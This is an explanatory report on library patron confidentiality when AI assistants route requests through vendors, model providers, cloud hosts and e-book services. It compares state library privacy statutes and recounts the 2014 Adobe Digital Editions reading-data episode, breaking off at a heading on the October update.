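# Keeping users' information confidential when an AI assistant relies on subcontractors and tools

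## What users are promised and where an assistant sends their words

Libraries, clinics, law firms and banks promise, in some form, to keep what people tell them confidential. Such organizations can now offer AI assistants, which are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and act on some of them by operating other software. The organization that offers the assistant, called the deployer, makes the promise to the user, but other companies that the user may never have heard of often do most of the assistant's work. Whether the user's words stay confidential once they reach those companies depends on contracts, law and how engineers build the assistant.

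For example, a patron opens the chat window on a public library's website and types that she wants books on leaving an abusive husband, and that he reads her email. The assistant suggests some titles. She signs in with her library card and asks to reserve one of them, an e-book that another reader has on loan. Six companies may handle parts of this brief exchange: the assistant's vendor, a model provider, a cloud host, the supplier of the catalogue, an e-book vendor and an analytics service.

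### The path of one request

A vendor is a company that supplies the deployer with a product or service under contract. The assistant's vendor receives the patron's message first, but even a simple chatbot can involve more than one vendor. *Library-Led AI* (2025) reports that when San José State University's library launched its chatbot in September 2020, Google's Dialogflow software matched questions to prepared answers and another company, Kommunicate, supplied the chat window.

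The vendor's servers receive the text of the patron's message, the time, her device's network address and, once she signs in, a token that stands for her account. Any of this can go into a log, the record that engineers keep to trace faults. How long the vendor keeps the log, called the retention period, depends on the library's contract.

A free-text box leads people to reveal more than a book search needs. The AI recommender in Libby, OverDrive's app for borrowing library e-books, instead has readers start with preset questions about category, age group and mood, according to Engadget's *Libby is adding an AI book recommendation feature*. Answering these questions gives a reader no reason to mention private details, such as a husband who reads her email.

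Vendors commonly rent a language model instead of training one. The vendor's software sends the model provider a prompt containing the patron's message, the earlier messages in the conversation, the vendor's standing instructions and a list of the tools available. The provider is then the vendor's subcontractor, which European data law calls a sub-processor, and the library may have no contract with it. BiblioCommons (2026), which supplies online catalogues to public libraries, describes such a chain. It tested three uses of AI over six months with four library systems, including Boston's, and built the prototypes on Anthropic's Claude models, which it ran through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models. BiblioCommons reports that it drew only on public material and used no patron data at any point. That is possible in a trial of book suggestions, but an assistant that places holds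 needs to know which patron each hold is for.

The model provider's terms determine what it keeps. OpenAI does not train models on the data that developers send through its programming interface unless they agree. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Some features also store the material needed to resume a task. The Conversations feature keeps its contents until someone deletes them.

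OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts and answers after processing them. However, features such as Conversations may still store content, and OpenAI keeps for human review any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also withdraw a model from the arrangement for a particular customer, with written notice. In *Protecting Patrons with Digital Vendors*, a talk at the Public Library Association's conference, Salo (2026) told librarians that AI chatbots retain everything people put into them. That is a sound assumption about any service whose terms nobody at the library has read, but it is too strong for a service with zero retention in its contract.

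Providers have a reason to keep logs, because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Axios, in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), quotes OpenAI's head of product policy on a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. OpenAI was then testing a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal and leave the text under the customer's control. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, prompts and answers for its strongest models are kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic gives some customers a temporary exemption for internal business applications, which does not cover public chat windows. It also lets certain products built on Claude extend an exemption to their own business customers.

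The model often runs in a cloud host's data centres, so the host's terms matter too. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' storage with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, Bedrock shared no customer content with model providers, according to *Data retention* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS itself keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days and may review them, but it keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor that moved to Fable 5 in June therefore changed who could read the patron's sentence, and Amazon changed it again within five months. AWS blocks calls to Fable 5 and its successors until the account holder accepts retention, so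 the vendor has to agree, but the library does not have to be told.

A language model on its own cannot check what the library owns. To do that, the assistant needs a tool, which is a program or outside service it can call. The message it sends to the tool is a tool call. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. An MCP server provides a list of its tools with a description of each, and the assistant's software puts that list into the prompt. When the model generates a call, the software sends the server the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the model filled in. In an example from the release notes for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool is "search" and its only argument is "otters".

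The model might fill the catalogue's free-text search field with "domestic violence" or with the patron's whole sentence, including her email. The search doesn't require her name, and since July no session has tied one MCP request to the next. A server can still issue a handle for the model to pass back, which would let the catalogue link all the searches in one conversation. The catalogue's supplier may also keep the search words. GVSU's *University Libraries Privacy Policies* tell users of the Michigan university's catalogue, which it licenses from the company EBSCO, that the data gathered there include their searches and whether they have signed in. The library receives no personal information, but EBSCO's own privacy policy governs the service.

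Some libraries instead connect their catalogues to the assistants patrons already use. Yale University announced a trial for catalogue searches (*Yale Library is testing an AI-powered connection for deeper searching*, 2026). NYCU Library's *Model Context Protocol* service goes further and shows patrons their loans and holds inside ChatGPT. Those records reach OpenAI through the patron's own account, on terms the library did not negotiate.

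Placing the hold requires identifying the patron. Through OverDrive's *Holds API*, the assistant's software sends the title's identifier, the patron's email address and an access token. To get the token, OverDrive's *Circulation APIs* require her to log in, for example with her library card number. OverDrive will email her when the book is ready, and she has said who else reads her email. OverDrive's reply to the software also repeats her address unless the software sets an option to leave it out, which OverDrive suggests for compliance with American children's privacy law. If the software passes the full reply to the model, the model provider and the cloud host receive her address along with her question about leaving her husband.

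Another e-book lender, hoopla, has developers put the library card number in the web address of the hold request. Web servers commonly log addresses, so card numbers can end up in log files that were not meant to hold them. A hold on a printed book would go to the library's circulation system, and Clarivate's *The Patron API* may let a program that can place a hold also read the patron's existing holds.

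OverDrive's February 2025 *Privacy Policy* allows the company to store card numbers, holds, lending history, reading progress and notes for as long as it deems necessary to provide its services. OverDrive promises not to sell the data, treats lending history as confidential and says it will try to narrow any court order for that history.

The remaining recipient is an analytics service, which measures how people use a site or app. OverDrive's programming interfaces may use Google Analytics to track what the company describes as anonymous usage data, and OverDrive's *Cookie Policy* names Firebase, another Google product, as part of Libby. An analytics script typically reports the page, the time, the device and its network address. Whether it also reports a book's title depends on how the site's owner set it up. The library's own pages may carry such scripts. Salo found trackers, mostly Google's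 and Facebook's, on 97 percent of Wisconsin public libraries' home pages and none on OverDrive's.

### Confidentiality, security and consent

The American Library Association's *Privacy*, a policy statement last amended in June 2025, defines confidentiality as a library holding information that identifies a person and keeping it private. For Salo, it means that only people with a legitimate need for the information may have access to it. The association treats security separately, as a set of practices that includes encryption, prompt software updates, access control and procedures for breaches. These practices keep intruders out, but they don't determine who should have access. If a library encrypts a patron's question and sends it to a company that has no need for it, the transfer is secure but still breaches confidentiality.

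Statements to users can blur the difference between hosting a chatbot securely and collecting no data. Duke Medical Center Library & Archives' *Meet our AI Library Chatbot* tells users that the chatbot runs on secure Duke servers, requires a login to keep out automated spam, and collects no data from them. Whether it collects data depends on what records the login system and chat software keep, not on whether the servers are secure.

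Under hoopla's *Privacy Policy*, visiting the platform counts as consent to the company's use of personal information. When an assistant places a hold for a patron, she neither visits the platform nor sees its terms. Oak Park Public Library's *Data Privacy* page warns patrons that outside vendors may collect their search history and location, and says they can choose not to use those vendors. In a chat window, patrons have that choice only if the assistant names the vendor before it acts. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the application to obtain the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

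Even if a patron understands and accepts a company's terms, that agreement is only between her and the company, and the library's promises to her still stand. In its *Privacy Statement*, Austin Public Library commits to disclosing customer information "to the customer only", apart from court orders and similar demands. Read literally, this rules out sharing it with an e-book vendor.

### Contextual integrity

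To judge these transfers one by one, a library needs a finer test than whether the information is secret or the person agreed to the transfer. Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information concerns), the type of information, and the transmission rule (the condition under which the information passes). The transmission rule can be, for example, consent, a duty of confidence, or a court order.

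The table applies the parameters to the hold and to a second flow, in which the e-book vendor's software reports the same title to an analytics company.

| Parameter | Proper flow | Improper flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The library's assistant | The e-book vendor's software |
| Recipient | The e-book vendor | An analytics company |
| Subject | The patron | The patron |
| Type of information | The title and an account token | The title and a device identifier |
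| Transmission rule | Use only to lend the book and announce that it is ready | Use to measure audiences, on the analytics company's own terms |

Both columns concern the same woman and book, but the second flow is improper because the recipient has no part in the loan and the rule no longer ties the data to the loan. Labeling the title "sensitive" or "not sensitive" would miss this difference because the label would be the same for both flows.

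The theory depends on norms that people in the setting recognize, but librarians do not fully agree on theirs. The American Library Association lets a library share identifying information with a vendor if the user gives explicit permission, or if the law or an existing contract requires it. The contract exception is wide because a library may already have signed a contract that requires it to share the data. Salo would allow less, letting a content vendor know that the library vouches for a patron but never who the patron is. By Salo's standard, the hold is proper only if the vendor cannot trace the token to a named person.

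Common practice is also an unreliable guide. Where nearly every library home page carries a tracker, one could argue that tracking has become the norm. Nissenbaum answers such objections by arguing that an established practice must also serve the purposes of its setting. Tracking can work against a library's purpose of letting people look things up, because a woman who fears exposure may not ask for the book.

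### Why libraries are an instructive case

Libraries promise their users broad confidentiality in writing. The American Library Association has recognized a right to privacy since 1939. Its code of ethics covers the information users seek as well as the material they borrow, so it also applies to questions they ask an assistant. By the association's count, 48 states have statutes that protect the confidentiality of library users' records, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions recognizing it.

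Long before they had language models, libraries also had to keep their promise of confidentiality while relying on outside companies for catalogues, databases and e-books. Their practice has not always matched that promise. Salo found a library privacy policy on the websites of only 37 percent of Wisconsin's public libraries. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* now tells libraries to find out which subprocessors an AI vendor uses and whether the system logs patrons' prompts.

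## State library confidentiality laws and the companies libraries hire

Several state laws that protect library users' records date from the early 1980s, and their drafters did not foresee an AI assistant that passes patrons' words through half a dozen companies. The protection for the patron who asked for books on leaving her husband depends on whether her state's law counts her question as a record and whom it forbids to disclose records.

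*Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Daignault, Lim and Ferri, 2026), written by members of a law clinic at Georgetown University, surveys the law of all fifty states and the District of Columbia as of December 2025. Forty-eight states and the District had library confidentiality statutes. Kentucky relies on two opinions of its attorney general, and Hawaii on a 1990 opinion from the office that administers its public records law. These opinions are not legally binding, and a Kentucky library that opened its circulation records to the public would face no penalty.

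The survey's main criticism is that these laws protect patrons' data only within the library, so patrons must rely on companies' good behavior once a vendor holds it. This is broadly right, but some statutes cover more than the survey suggests and others cover less, depending on a few words in each statute.

### Exemptions and prohibitions

The count of 48 includes statutes that do little more than let a library refuse requests for its records. Public records laws allow anyone to demand government documents, and some states protect library records only by exempting them from such demands. These exemptions do not protect a patron whose library wants to share her record with a company. In Kansas, a public agency does not have to hand over the records unless another law requires it. In Nebraska, the official who keeps the records may withhold them. Daignault and colleagues observe that Idaho's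 exemption may likewise leave a library free to disclose them.

Missouri's law was of this kind until 2014. No library, employee or agent could "be required to" release a record. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill No. 1085* (2014) struck out those three words, which turned a right to refuse into a ban on disclosure, and extended the ban to contractors. Librarians had lobbied for the bill because they wanted it to cover digital items from outside vendors, according to School Library Journal's *Missouri Extends Protection of Library Records Data to Digital Materials*. The section kept its old title, which still appears over the current text in FindLaw's *Disclosure of library records not required* (2025).

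### Whether the duty reaches a contractor

Missouri now forbids disclosure by any "third party contracted by a library" that receives, transmits, maintains or stores library records. The assistant's vendor fits this description, but the model provider and the cloud host may not, because their contracts are with the vendor.

The vendor could still be making an illegal disclosure when it sends a record to the model provider. Missouri allows disclosure only at the patron's written request or under certain court orders, with no exception for running the library. Under a strict reading, a library could not place a hold with an e-book vendor unless the patron had asked in writing. A court could avoid that result by holding that a library does not "disclose" a record to a company that processes it for the library. The legislature evidently expected contractors to receive and transmit records, which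 supports this reading for the vendor. The support is weaker for a model provider that the library has never dealt with. A cautious library would get written consent before the assistant acts, and the statute lets the library design the form.

The section begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of any other law to the contrary". Daignault and colleagues read this as an exception that leaves library records exposed to laws such as the Patriot Act. In a statute, the phrase ordinarily has the opposite effect, making the section prevail over conflicting laws. The survey is right about the Patriot Act, but the reason is that a state cannot override a federal statute. The library section should still prevail over another Missouri law that permitted disclosure.

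*The Library Privacy Act* (Michigan Legislature, 1982) forbids disclosure by a library or its "employee or agent", a term that includes any person "lawfully performing services on behalf of a library under a written contract". The contract need not be with the library itself, so a model provider that has a written contract with the library's vendor might qualify, if a court accepted that it was serving the library and not only the vendor.

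The survey concludes that Michigan's e-book vendors may not disclose records, which follows from the definition. It also concludes that the act stops AI companies from releasing records they have collected, since only libraries, employees and agents may disclose without consent or a court order. This second conclusion does not follow, because the act restricts only the people it names, and a company outside the definition has no duty under it. A separate Michigan law does cover sellers of reading material.

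Michigan also lacks a general exception for library operations. Without written consent or a court order, a library may disclose records only to a collection agency or for interlibrary loans. The act counts a collection agency as an agent but separately permits libraries to send it records, which suggests that giving a record to an agent is itself a disclosure. If so, a Michigan library needs written consent before it sends a patron's record to the assistant's vendor. The consent must come from the person liable for paying for or returning the materials, which is hard to apply to a question a patron asks the assistant, since it involves no materials to return.

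Public.Law's *Government Code section 7927.105* (2022) shows that California requires public agencies to keep library patrons' records confidential and extends that duty to any "private actor" that keeps the records for them. Daignault and colleagues discuss this section at length without mentioning the private-actor clause, although it answers their central worry about vendors. Ballotpedia's *Section 6267, California Government Code* shows almost the same wording in the predecessor section.

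California's test depends on what a company does with the records, regardless of who signed the contract. A cloud host that stores chat transcripts for the library's vendor is probably covered. A model provider's abuse-monitoring log is a harder case, because the provider could argue that it keeps the log to protect its own service and not on behalf of a library.

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Library records* (2014), does not specify who must obey it. Library records "shall be confidential and shall not be disclosed", except "to the extent necessary for the proper operation of such library". This could bind anyone who holds the records, or only libraries, since the exception concerns only their operation.

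Daignault and colleagues fear that the exception for "proper operation" will let libraries pass confidential information to AI services as those services become part of daily work. The risk is real, but the words "to the extent necessary" limit the exception. Placing the patron's hold requires a title and an account, but not her remark that her husband reads her email. Under this wording, a library would have to justify each piece of data it sends, much as it would under contextual integrity.

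According to FindLaw's *Reports by libraries. Confidentiality of records* (2025), Connecticut libraries may disclose records to their "officers, employees and agents" as necessary for operation, but to a "third party" only by court order or with the user's written permission. An AI assistant's vendor may see a patron's question without either one only if it counts as an agent, a term the law does not define.

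In law, "agent" usually means a person or company that acts for another, and in the statute the word appears beside "officers" and "employees". It therefore more likely covers the company behind the software than the software itself, though the survey suggests that it might include AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks. Library Connection, a consortium of Connecticut libraries, has a policy that allows it to share patron data with outside vendors as needed for the services they provide. The policy is evidence of how libraries read the statute, but a court could read it differently.

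A newer Connecticut provision would bar libraries from signing e-book contracts that require them to violate the confidentiality law. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Libraries* (2026), however, it applies only after other states with a combined population of at least seven million have passed similar laws. It also covers only publishers and companies that license their e-books and audiobooks, so it would not apply to a contract for an AI assistant.

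South Dakota's four-sentence law, the South Dakota Legislature's *Confidential library records* (1983), does not mention contractors. It provides that information in public library records "may not be released" except by court order or at the request of a child's parent. Daignault and colleagues infer that the legislature either never considered third parties or meant to let them disclose. But the law could also be read to cover vendors, because it forbids release without limiting the ban to libraries. It has no exception for the patron's own consent. It protects library officers and employees who maintain a checkout system, but not a company that runs one for them. The survey found no court decision on the statute, so no court is known to have adopted either reading.

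Two other states come closer to covering every company in the chain. Under the Montana Legislature's *Nondisclosure of library records* (2025), "no person" may disclose a library record, so the ban covers the vendor, the model provider and the cloud host. Rhode Island makes disclosure a crime for companies as well as individuals, and its law, quoted in a footnote to the survey, expressly covers disclosure "through or by a remote computing service". That wording may not help this patron, because it concerns records of "video films, records, cassettes, or the like", and a court would have to decide whether e-books are similar enough to those items.

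### Whether the patron's question is a library record

Some states explicitly protect the questions library users ask. New York's list of library records includes "reference queries" and "computer database searches", and California's includes "information requests, or inquiries". The Vermont General Assembly's *Library Patron Records* covers "research questions posed". A request to an assistant for books on a subject easily fits all of these descriptions, whether a person or a program answers it.

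Other states' laws fit this case less closely. Ohio protects information that a person provides to help "a librarian" answer a question, and an assistant is not a librarian. But Ohio also protects requests for materials on a particular subject, and the patron did ask for books. Missouri's definition of library material includes any application or website that a library makes available, so a record that she used the assistant may be protected regardless of what she typed.

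The closest court decision is from a New York trial court in 1997. Employees of Quad/Graphics had used a regional library system's internet service on work computers for personal purposes, and the company asked the library system for the identification numbers it had issued to them. The court refused the request. Daignault and colleagues infer that conversations with an AI system run by a New York library would probably be private too. The inference is reasonable, although the court was protecting the users' identities and did not have to rule on anything they had typed.

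Most of these laws apply only to records that identify a patron. The patron's first message contains no name, and a log that holds only that message may not identify anyone. Once she signs in, the vendor can connect the conversation to an account token, and the library can connect the token to a library card. New Mexico's law covers information that identifies a patron "when combined with other available information", and Utah's has a similar clause, so a log stored under a token probably counts as a record in both states. Iowa's law allows for combination only with other *public* records, and a vendor's table of accounts probably isn't one.

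Matching of this kind already happens. WNYLRC, a council of libraries in western New York, published a question from an academic library that asks its technical staff to investigate when database vendors report suspected illegal downloading. A vendor may therefore start a process that identifies a user, even if the vendor's own data contains no names.

### The model provider's log

The copy of a patron's question in a model provider's log may not be a library record, even if the copy on the library's own server is. Michigan defines a record as information "retained by a library", and Connecticut's law covers records "maintained by libraries". Read literally, neither phrase covers a log that exists only on the provider's machines.

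A library can argue that data a company holds for it still belongs to the library. Library Connection's policy supports this argument by declaring patron information records to be the property of the library concerned. A similar clause in the library's contract with the AI assistant's vendor would strengthen the library's position, but the vendor would also need one in its contract with the model provider.

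Daignault and colleagues repeatedly advise libraries to minimize the data they store. This is good advice, since nobody can demand or steal a transcript that no longer exists. But if a Michigan library deletes its transcript and the model provider keeps a log, the only surviving copy is the one that the definition, read literally, covers least clearly. The library should still delete its copy, and it should also make sure the provider keeps none, for example through zero data retention.

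Missouri and Montana define records more broadly, to include those "received or generated by a library". A patron who types a question into the library's website has arguably sent it to the library, and the provider's log is a copy of what the library received. But the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* excludes records "not retained or retrieved by personal identifier", an exclusion that the survey does not mention. A provider that files its logs by time or business customer rather than by patron could rely on this exclusion, so Montana's ban may not cover those logs even though it applies to everyone in the chain.

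In New York, a protected record must contain identifying details about a library user. In California, it must identify the patron's borrowing or use of library resources. Neither state requires that a library hold the record. If the assistant's software passes OverDrive's full reply to the model, including the email address, the provider's log would meet both definitions. The dispute would then be over whether the provider has a duty to keep the log confidential.

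### Who is liable

What the patron can do if someone at one of these companies discloses her question varies from state to state even more than the definitions do.

| Jurisdiction | Who may face a claim or penalty | Remedy or penalty in the library law |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Presumably whoever violates the section, contractors included | Complaint to the attorney general within 180 days of the violation; private suit for damages, with punitive damages and attorney's fees at the court's discretion |
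| Michigan | The library, for its own violations and those of its employees and agents; an employee or agent only for a knowing violation | Actual damages or $250, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees; suit within 180 days after the patron knew or had reason to know |
| Montana | Any person | Misdemeanor; actual damages or $100, whichever is greater; possible attorney's fees |
| Vermont | The library that disclosed the records | Civil suit, with no amount set |
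| Colorado | Library officials, employees and volunteers | Fine of up to $300 |
| Rhode Island | Any individual or company | Fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both; civil suit for damages and attorney's fees |
| District of Columbia | Library officers, employees and agents | Fine of up to $300; actual damages or $250, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees |
| California, Connecticut, New York, South Dakota | Nobody named in the section | None in the section |

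In Michigan, if a vendor's engineers expose a file of conversations by mistake and a court treats that as a disclosure, the library owes each patron at least $250. The vendor owes patrons nothing under the act because it did not act knowingly. The library can recover that money from the vendor only if the contract they sign provides for it.

A Vermont library may give records to its agents, but the ban on disclosure lists only officers, employees and volunteers, and a patron can sue only the library. If a patron's record leaked from the model provider, the library could argue that it had lawfully shared the record with an agent and that someone else disclosed it. The patron might then have no claim against anyone under that chapter of Vermont law.

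Colorado has a similar gap. The duty in Counsel Stack's *Privacy of user records* (2026) covers any information that identifies a person as having used the library, but it falls on the "publicly supported library". The $300 fine, set out in FindLaw's *Privacy of user records* (2025), falls on officials, employees and volunteers, so a company that exposes the questions of every patron in the county risks no fine under this section.

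Of the states compared here, Missouri gives patrons the strongest combination of protections, with a duty on contractors, a private right to sue and the possibility of punitive damages. A patron who loses has to pay the other side's legal fees only if the case was without foundation. Its weak point is the deadline for complaining to the attorney general, which runs from the violation itself. Michigan's deadline runs only from when the patron knew or had reason to know of the violation, which is a better rule when information is transferred without the patron's knowledge.

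### Why there are few cases

Cases in which a patron has recovered money under any of these statutes are hard to find. The court decisions in the survey mostly concern outsiders who wanted records or names. Besides the New York employer, these outsiders include the defendants in a Florida road-accident case, who asked for a list of the library books on brain injuries that the plaintiff's family had borrowed, and were refused by the court. In Colorado, an appeals court held that the law protected the identity of a person who had challenged a library book, and the legislature then amended the statute to reverse the result. None of these decisions made a vendor pay for disclosing a patron's record.

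Patrons sued the Pierce County Library System after an intruder copied files in April 2025, according to a News Tribune report relayed by Price (2025) in *Washington State*. The breach exposed basic personal details of more than 335,000 people, including names and dates of birth. But theft fits poorly under laws that forbid a library to "release or disclose" a record, because the library did not choose to hand anything over. The suit is therefore weak evidence that anyone enforces those laws.

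Such cases are probably scarce mainly because patrons never find out. A patron who asks a chatbot for a book does not see her prompt go to a model provider or the log that stays there, and none of the statutory sections compared here requires a company to tell her. If she does find out, she must prove the disclosure, which only the companies' records can show. If she wins, she can expect $100 in Montana or $250 in Michigan unless she proves a larger loss. She would also have to discuss in court the question she wanted to keep private.

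Public officials have little reason to act in her place. Missouri's attorney general must review each complaint but can decide whether to sue. A draft of Vermont's library law included a fine of up to $100 and a $2,500 limit on damages. The Vermont Library Association (2008) asked for the fine to be dropped "to minimize the enforcement burden on the state". The law now in force has neither the fine nor the limit, so enforcement depends on patrons willing to sue their own library.

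The statutes still affect what libraries do, because libraries base their policies on them. Christian County Library's *Confidentiality of Library Records and Third Party Partners Privacy Policy* states that every company the Missouri library hires must follow both the policy and state law. State law does bind a direct contractor that holds library records. But the policy binds a company only if the company has agreed to it, and a model provider two contracts away from the library may never have seen it.

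## Adobe's e-book software and the record of library vendors

In 2014 Adobe supplied software to libraries through their e-book vendors, much as a model provider often serves an AI assistant's customers through the assistant's vendor now. Public libraries lent e-books through OverDrive, Baker & Taylor's Axis 360 and the 3M Cloud Library. All three relied on Adobe's digital rights management (DRM), which restricts copying and makes a loan expire, according to School Library Journal's *Librarians, IT Experts Respond to Adobe Spying Accusations*. Libraries that used these services usually had to go through them to reach Adobe. When the University of Connecticut's library wanted Adobe to change its software, it asked its e-book vendors to argue for the change on its behalf.

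To borrow an e-book on a computer, a patron downloaded a small text file that her reading program used to locate and fetch the protected book. Micah Bowers, whose company Bluefire makes a competing program, described this step in a comment on Copyright and Technology's *Adobe's Latest E-Book Misstep*. Many libraries recommended Adobe's free program, Adobe Digital Editions, which could also copy the borrowed book to an e-reader that had no wireless connection. According to Wellesley College, Adobe released version 4 on September 8, 2014.

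### Capturing the traffic

Within a month, someone studying Adobe's DRM noticed that version 4 sent a surprising amount of data to Adobe, and told Nate Hoffelder, who ran the blog The Digital Reader. Hoffelder recorded his computer's network traffic with Wireshark and found that the software was sending Adobe unencrypted data on which e-books he had opened, which pages he had read and in what order. At his request, the security researcher Benjamin Daniel Mussler repeated the test and got the same result. Hoffelder asked Adobe for comment, got none, and on October 6 published the post that appears in Zeus News' *Adobe is Spying on Users, Collecting Data on Their eBook Libraries*.

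Ars Technica and Liza Daly of Safari Books soon confirmed much of his account. Later in the month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, ran its own tests and found that each time the program started, it sent Adobe the titles, pages read and reading time from the previous session. These confirmations are credible because the testers watched the data leave a computer rather than relying on Adobe's description of its software.

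This kind of test works only if the tester controls the machine that sends the data. When an AI assistant's vendor forwards a patron's question from its own servers to a model provider, neither the patron nor the library can record that transfer.

The program did not encrypt the logs, so the reader's internet provider and anyone on the same public Wi-Fi network could have read them. Price (2014) pointed out in *Update to Adobe Digital Editions Now Online (Version 4.01)* that many library catalogues also sent searches unencrypted when the patron had not logged in. Someone on the same wireless network could match those searches to a particular device.

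### What Adobe received

On October 18, the City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned library patrons in *Privacy Concerns with Adobe Digital Editions 4.0 and E-book borrowing* (2014) that Adobe might have received each book's title, author, publisher, year, subject and description, along with information about every page they read. Andromeda Yelton, a librarian and programmer who analyzed the software, wrote in a comment on the LITA Blog (2014), run by the American Library Association's technology division, that the software also recorded when the reader opened each page.

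Adobe published its own list on October 7 and gave a purpose for each item. The list, which infoDOCKET's *New and Old* reproduces, leaves out the page-by-page record. The table compares the list with the privacy page that Adobe (2014) published on October 23.

| Data | Purpose Adobe gave on October 7 | Adobe's privacy page of October 23 |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | To authenticate the user | Adobe may collect a unique value in its place |
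| Device ID | To enforce publishers' limits on the number of devices | Adobe may collect a unique value in its place |
| Application ID | To make sure that only certified programs open the book | Adobe may collect it |
| Network address | To find the reader's broad location, because prices vary by place | Adobe stores only the country |
| Time spent reading | To let publishers charge by reading time | Adobe may collect it |
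| Percentage read | To let publishers charge by the share of a book read | Adobe may collect it |
| Title, author, list price, ISBN, download date, distributor | The publisher supplies these with the license | The e-book provider supplies these so that the book can reach the device |

Reading time and percentage read help the publisher with billing, but a patron gains nothing from sending them. Under the metered model that Adobe described, a publisher might charge a library for the hours its patrons spent on a book instead of for a 30-day loan. The publisher could calculate even that bill from the total hours for the title, without a record of who read it.

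Adobe's general explanation, that it collected the data to validate licenses, also fits the evidence poorly. The DRM still worked when a user blocked the server that received the logs, according to a post by Eric Hellman, an engineer who founded the e-book site Unglue.it (collected on the same page as Go To Hellman's *GITenberg*, 2014). An industry source told *Copyright and Technology* that the program also sent data about e-books without DRM, which have no license to check. School Library Journal inferred that Adobe collected everything for convenience, so that it could test any file against every kind of license it managed.

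Hellman thought the program looked like a half-finished system for synchronizing devices, which lets a reader stop on a tablet and resume at the same page on a phone. Monique Sendze, who oversaw technology at Douglas County Libraries in Colorado, told School Library Journal that synchronizing requires the reader's position in the book and an identifier for the device. But version 4 did not synchronize anything. Yelton also pointed out that synchronizing requires only the last page opened, and that the reader's device can encrypt this information so the company storing it never learns the title.

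Jason Griffey, a library software developer, proposed another design, in which the device would combine the user's ID with the book's ID, use a hash function to turn the result into a string that is hard to reverse, and send only that string and the page position. This would hide the title from a stranger but not necessarily from Adobe. A company that knows its users' IDs and has a list of books can compute the string for every pair and look for a match, unless the device also mixes in a secret that the company lacks.

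Bluefire already offered synchronization to readers who opted in. Bowers told Hellman that Bluefire did not know which books those readers were reading. Hellman found his answers convincing, though they came from an interview and not from a test of the software.

### Books the patron had not opened in the program

Hoffelder's most alarming claim was that the program had scanned his hard disk and sent Adobe a list of every e-book on it, including books he had never opened in Digital Editions. Not everyone could reproduce this. Adobe denied the claim on October 7, saying it collected information only about the book "currently being read". The next day, Seattle Public Library's *Addressing data privacy issues around Adobe Digital Editions* (2014) told patrons that Hoffelder's samples seemed to confirm the page logging.

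The scanning claim was partly right. Further tests showed that the listed books were on an e-reader attached to Hoffelder's computer, not on the hard disk, and he corrected his post. Galen Charlton of Equinox Software, a library software company, reproduced the behavior with an old Sony Reader. EFF reproduced it with a Sony PRS-600 and saw the program report books that the owner had added to or deleted from the device but never opened in Digital Editions. EFF also found that the program took information from Nook and Boyue e-readers.

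Bowers guessed that the program opened the files on an attached e-reader only to display their titles and covers. Charlton did not object to that, since moving books to e-readers was one of the program's functions, but he objected to what it then transmitted. In his example, a man who has owned a Nook for years learns that he can borrow library e-books, and installs version 4 to move his first loan to the device. The program could then send Adobe the titles of every book on his Nook, bought or borrowed.

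Adobe changed its wording in a reply to the American Library Association, saying it had designed the program to collect data only on e-books opened in Digital Editions or stored in the program's library folder, and on no other e-book "on the user's computer". But in EFF's tests, the program also collected data on books on the Sony Reader, which met neither condition. Adobe's statement may still be accurate about what it intended, since a fault could have caused the extra collection, and the evidence does not show that Adobe wanted the contents of people's e-readers.

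### Who had to act

OverDrive told School Library Journal that it was in contact with Adobe and monitoring the situation. In a statement that the LITA Blog quotes, it also pointed out that its app did not use Digital Editions 4. Patrons who read through that app on a phone or tablet were therefore unaffected. Baker & Taylor said it was working with customers and Adobe on their concerns.

It is unclear how many patrons version 4 exposed. The American Library Association wrote that thousands of libraries and many tens of thousands of readers used Digital Editions, but that figure is not limited to version 4. Wellesley Reference, a Massachusetts library's blog, called the affected group "a fairly narrow slice" of e-book users in *Privacy and Adobe DIgital Edtions* (2014).

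Libraries could protect some patrons without waiting for Adobe. UConn Libraries pointed readers to an earlier version of the program. Wake Forest University's ZSR Library noted in *Patron Privacy and Adobe Digital Editions* that the university did not install version 4 on its standard computers and that the library recommended Bluefire for tablets and e-readers. Patrons had these choices because several programs could open the same loan, but a patron who types into a library's chat window can't choose a different model provider.

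In the American Library Association's *Adobe responds to ALA on egregious data breach* (2014), the association's president, Courtney Young, argued that the unencrypted transmission "sidesteps state laws" that protect library reading records. The word fits because the patron's own computer sent the data straight to Adobe, and the library disclosed nothing. A statute that only forbids libraries to disclose records would not obviously apply. California's clause on private actors might apply, but only if Adobe kept the logs on a library's behalf, and the purposes Adobe listed were mostly its own and the publishers'.

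Adobe relied on a clause in its license agreement that allowed the software to connect a customer's computer to Adobe "without notice", for purposes "such as" license validation and providing extra features. The words "such as" left the list of purposes open. The clause also applied Adobe's general privacy policy to the data. Gary Price, who edits infoDOCKET, found no way for users to opt out. Hellman replied that a privacy policy is not "a magic incantation" that makes everything legal, and that even an encrypted stream of library patrons' reading data might break state law. Even if the clause bound the user, the library still had to keep its own promise of confidentiality.

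### The October update

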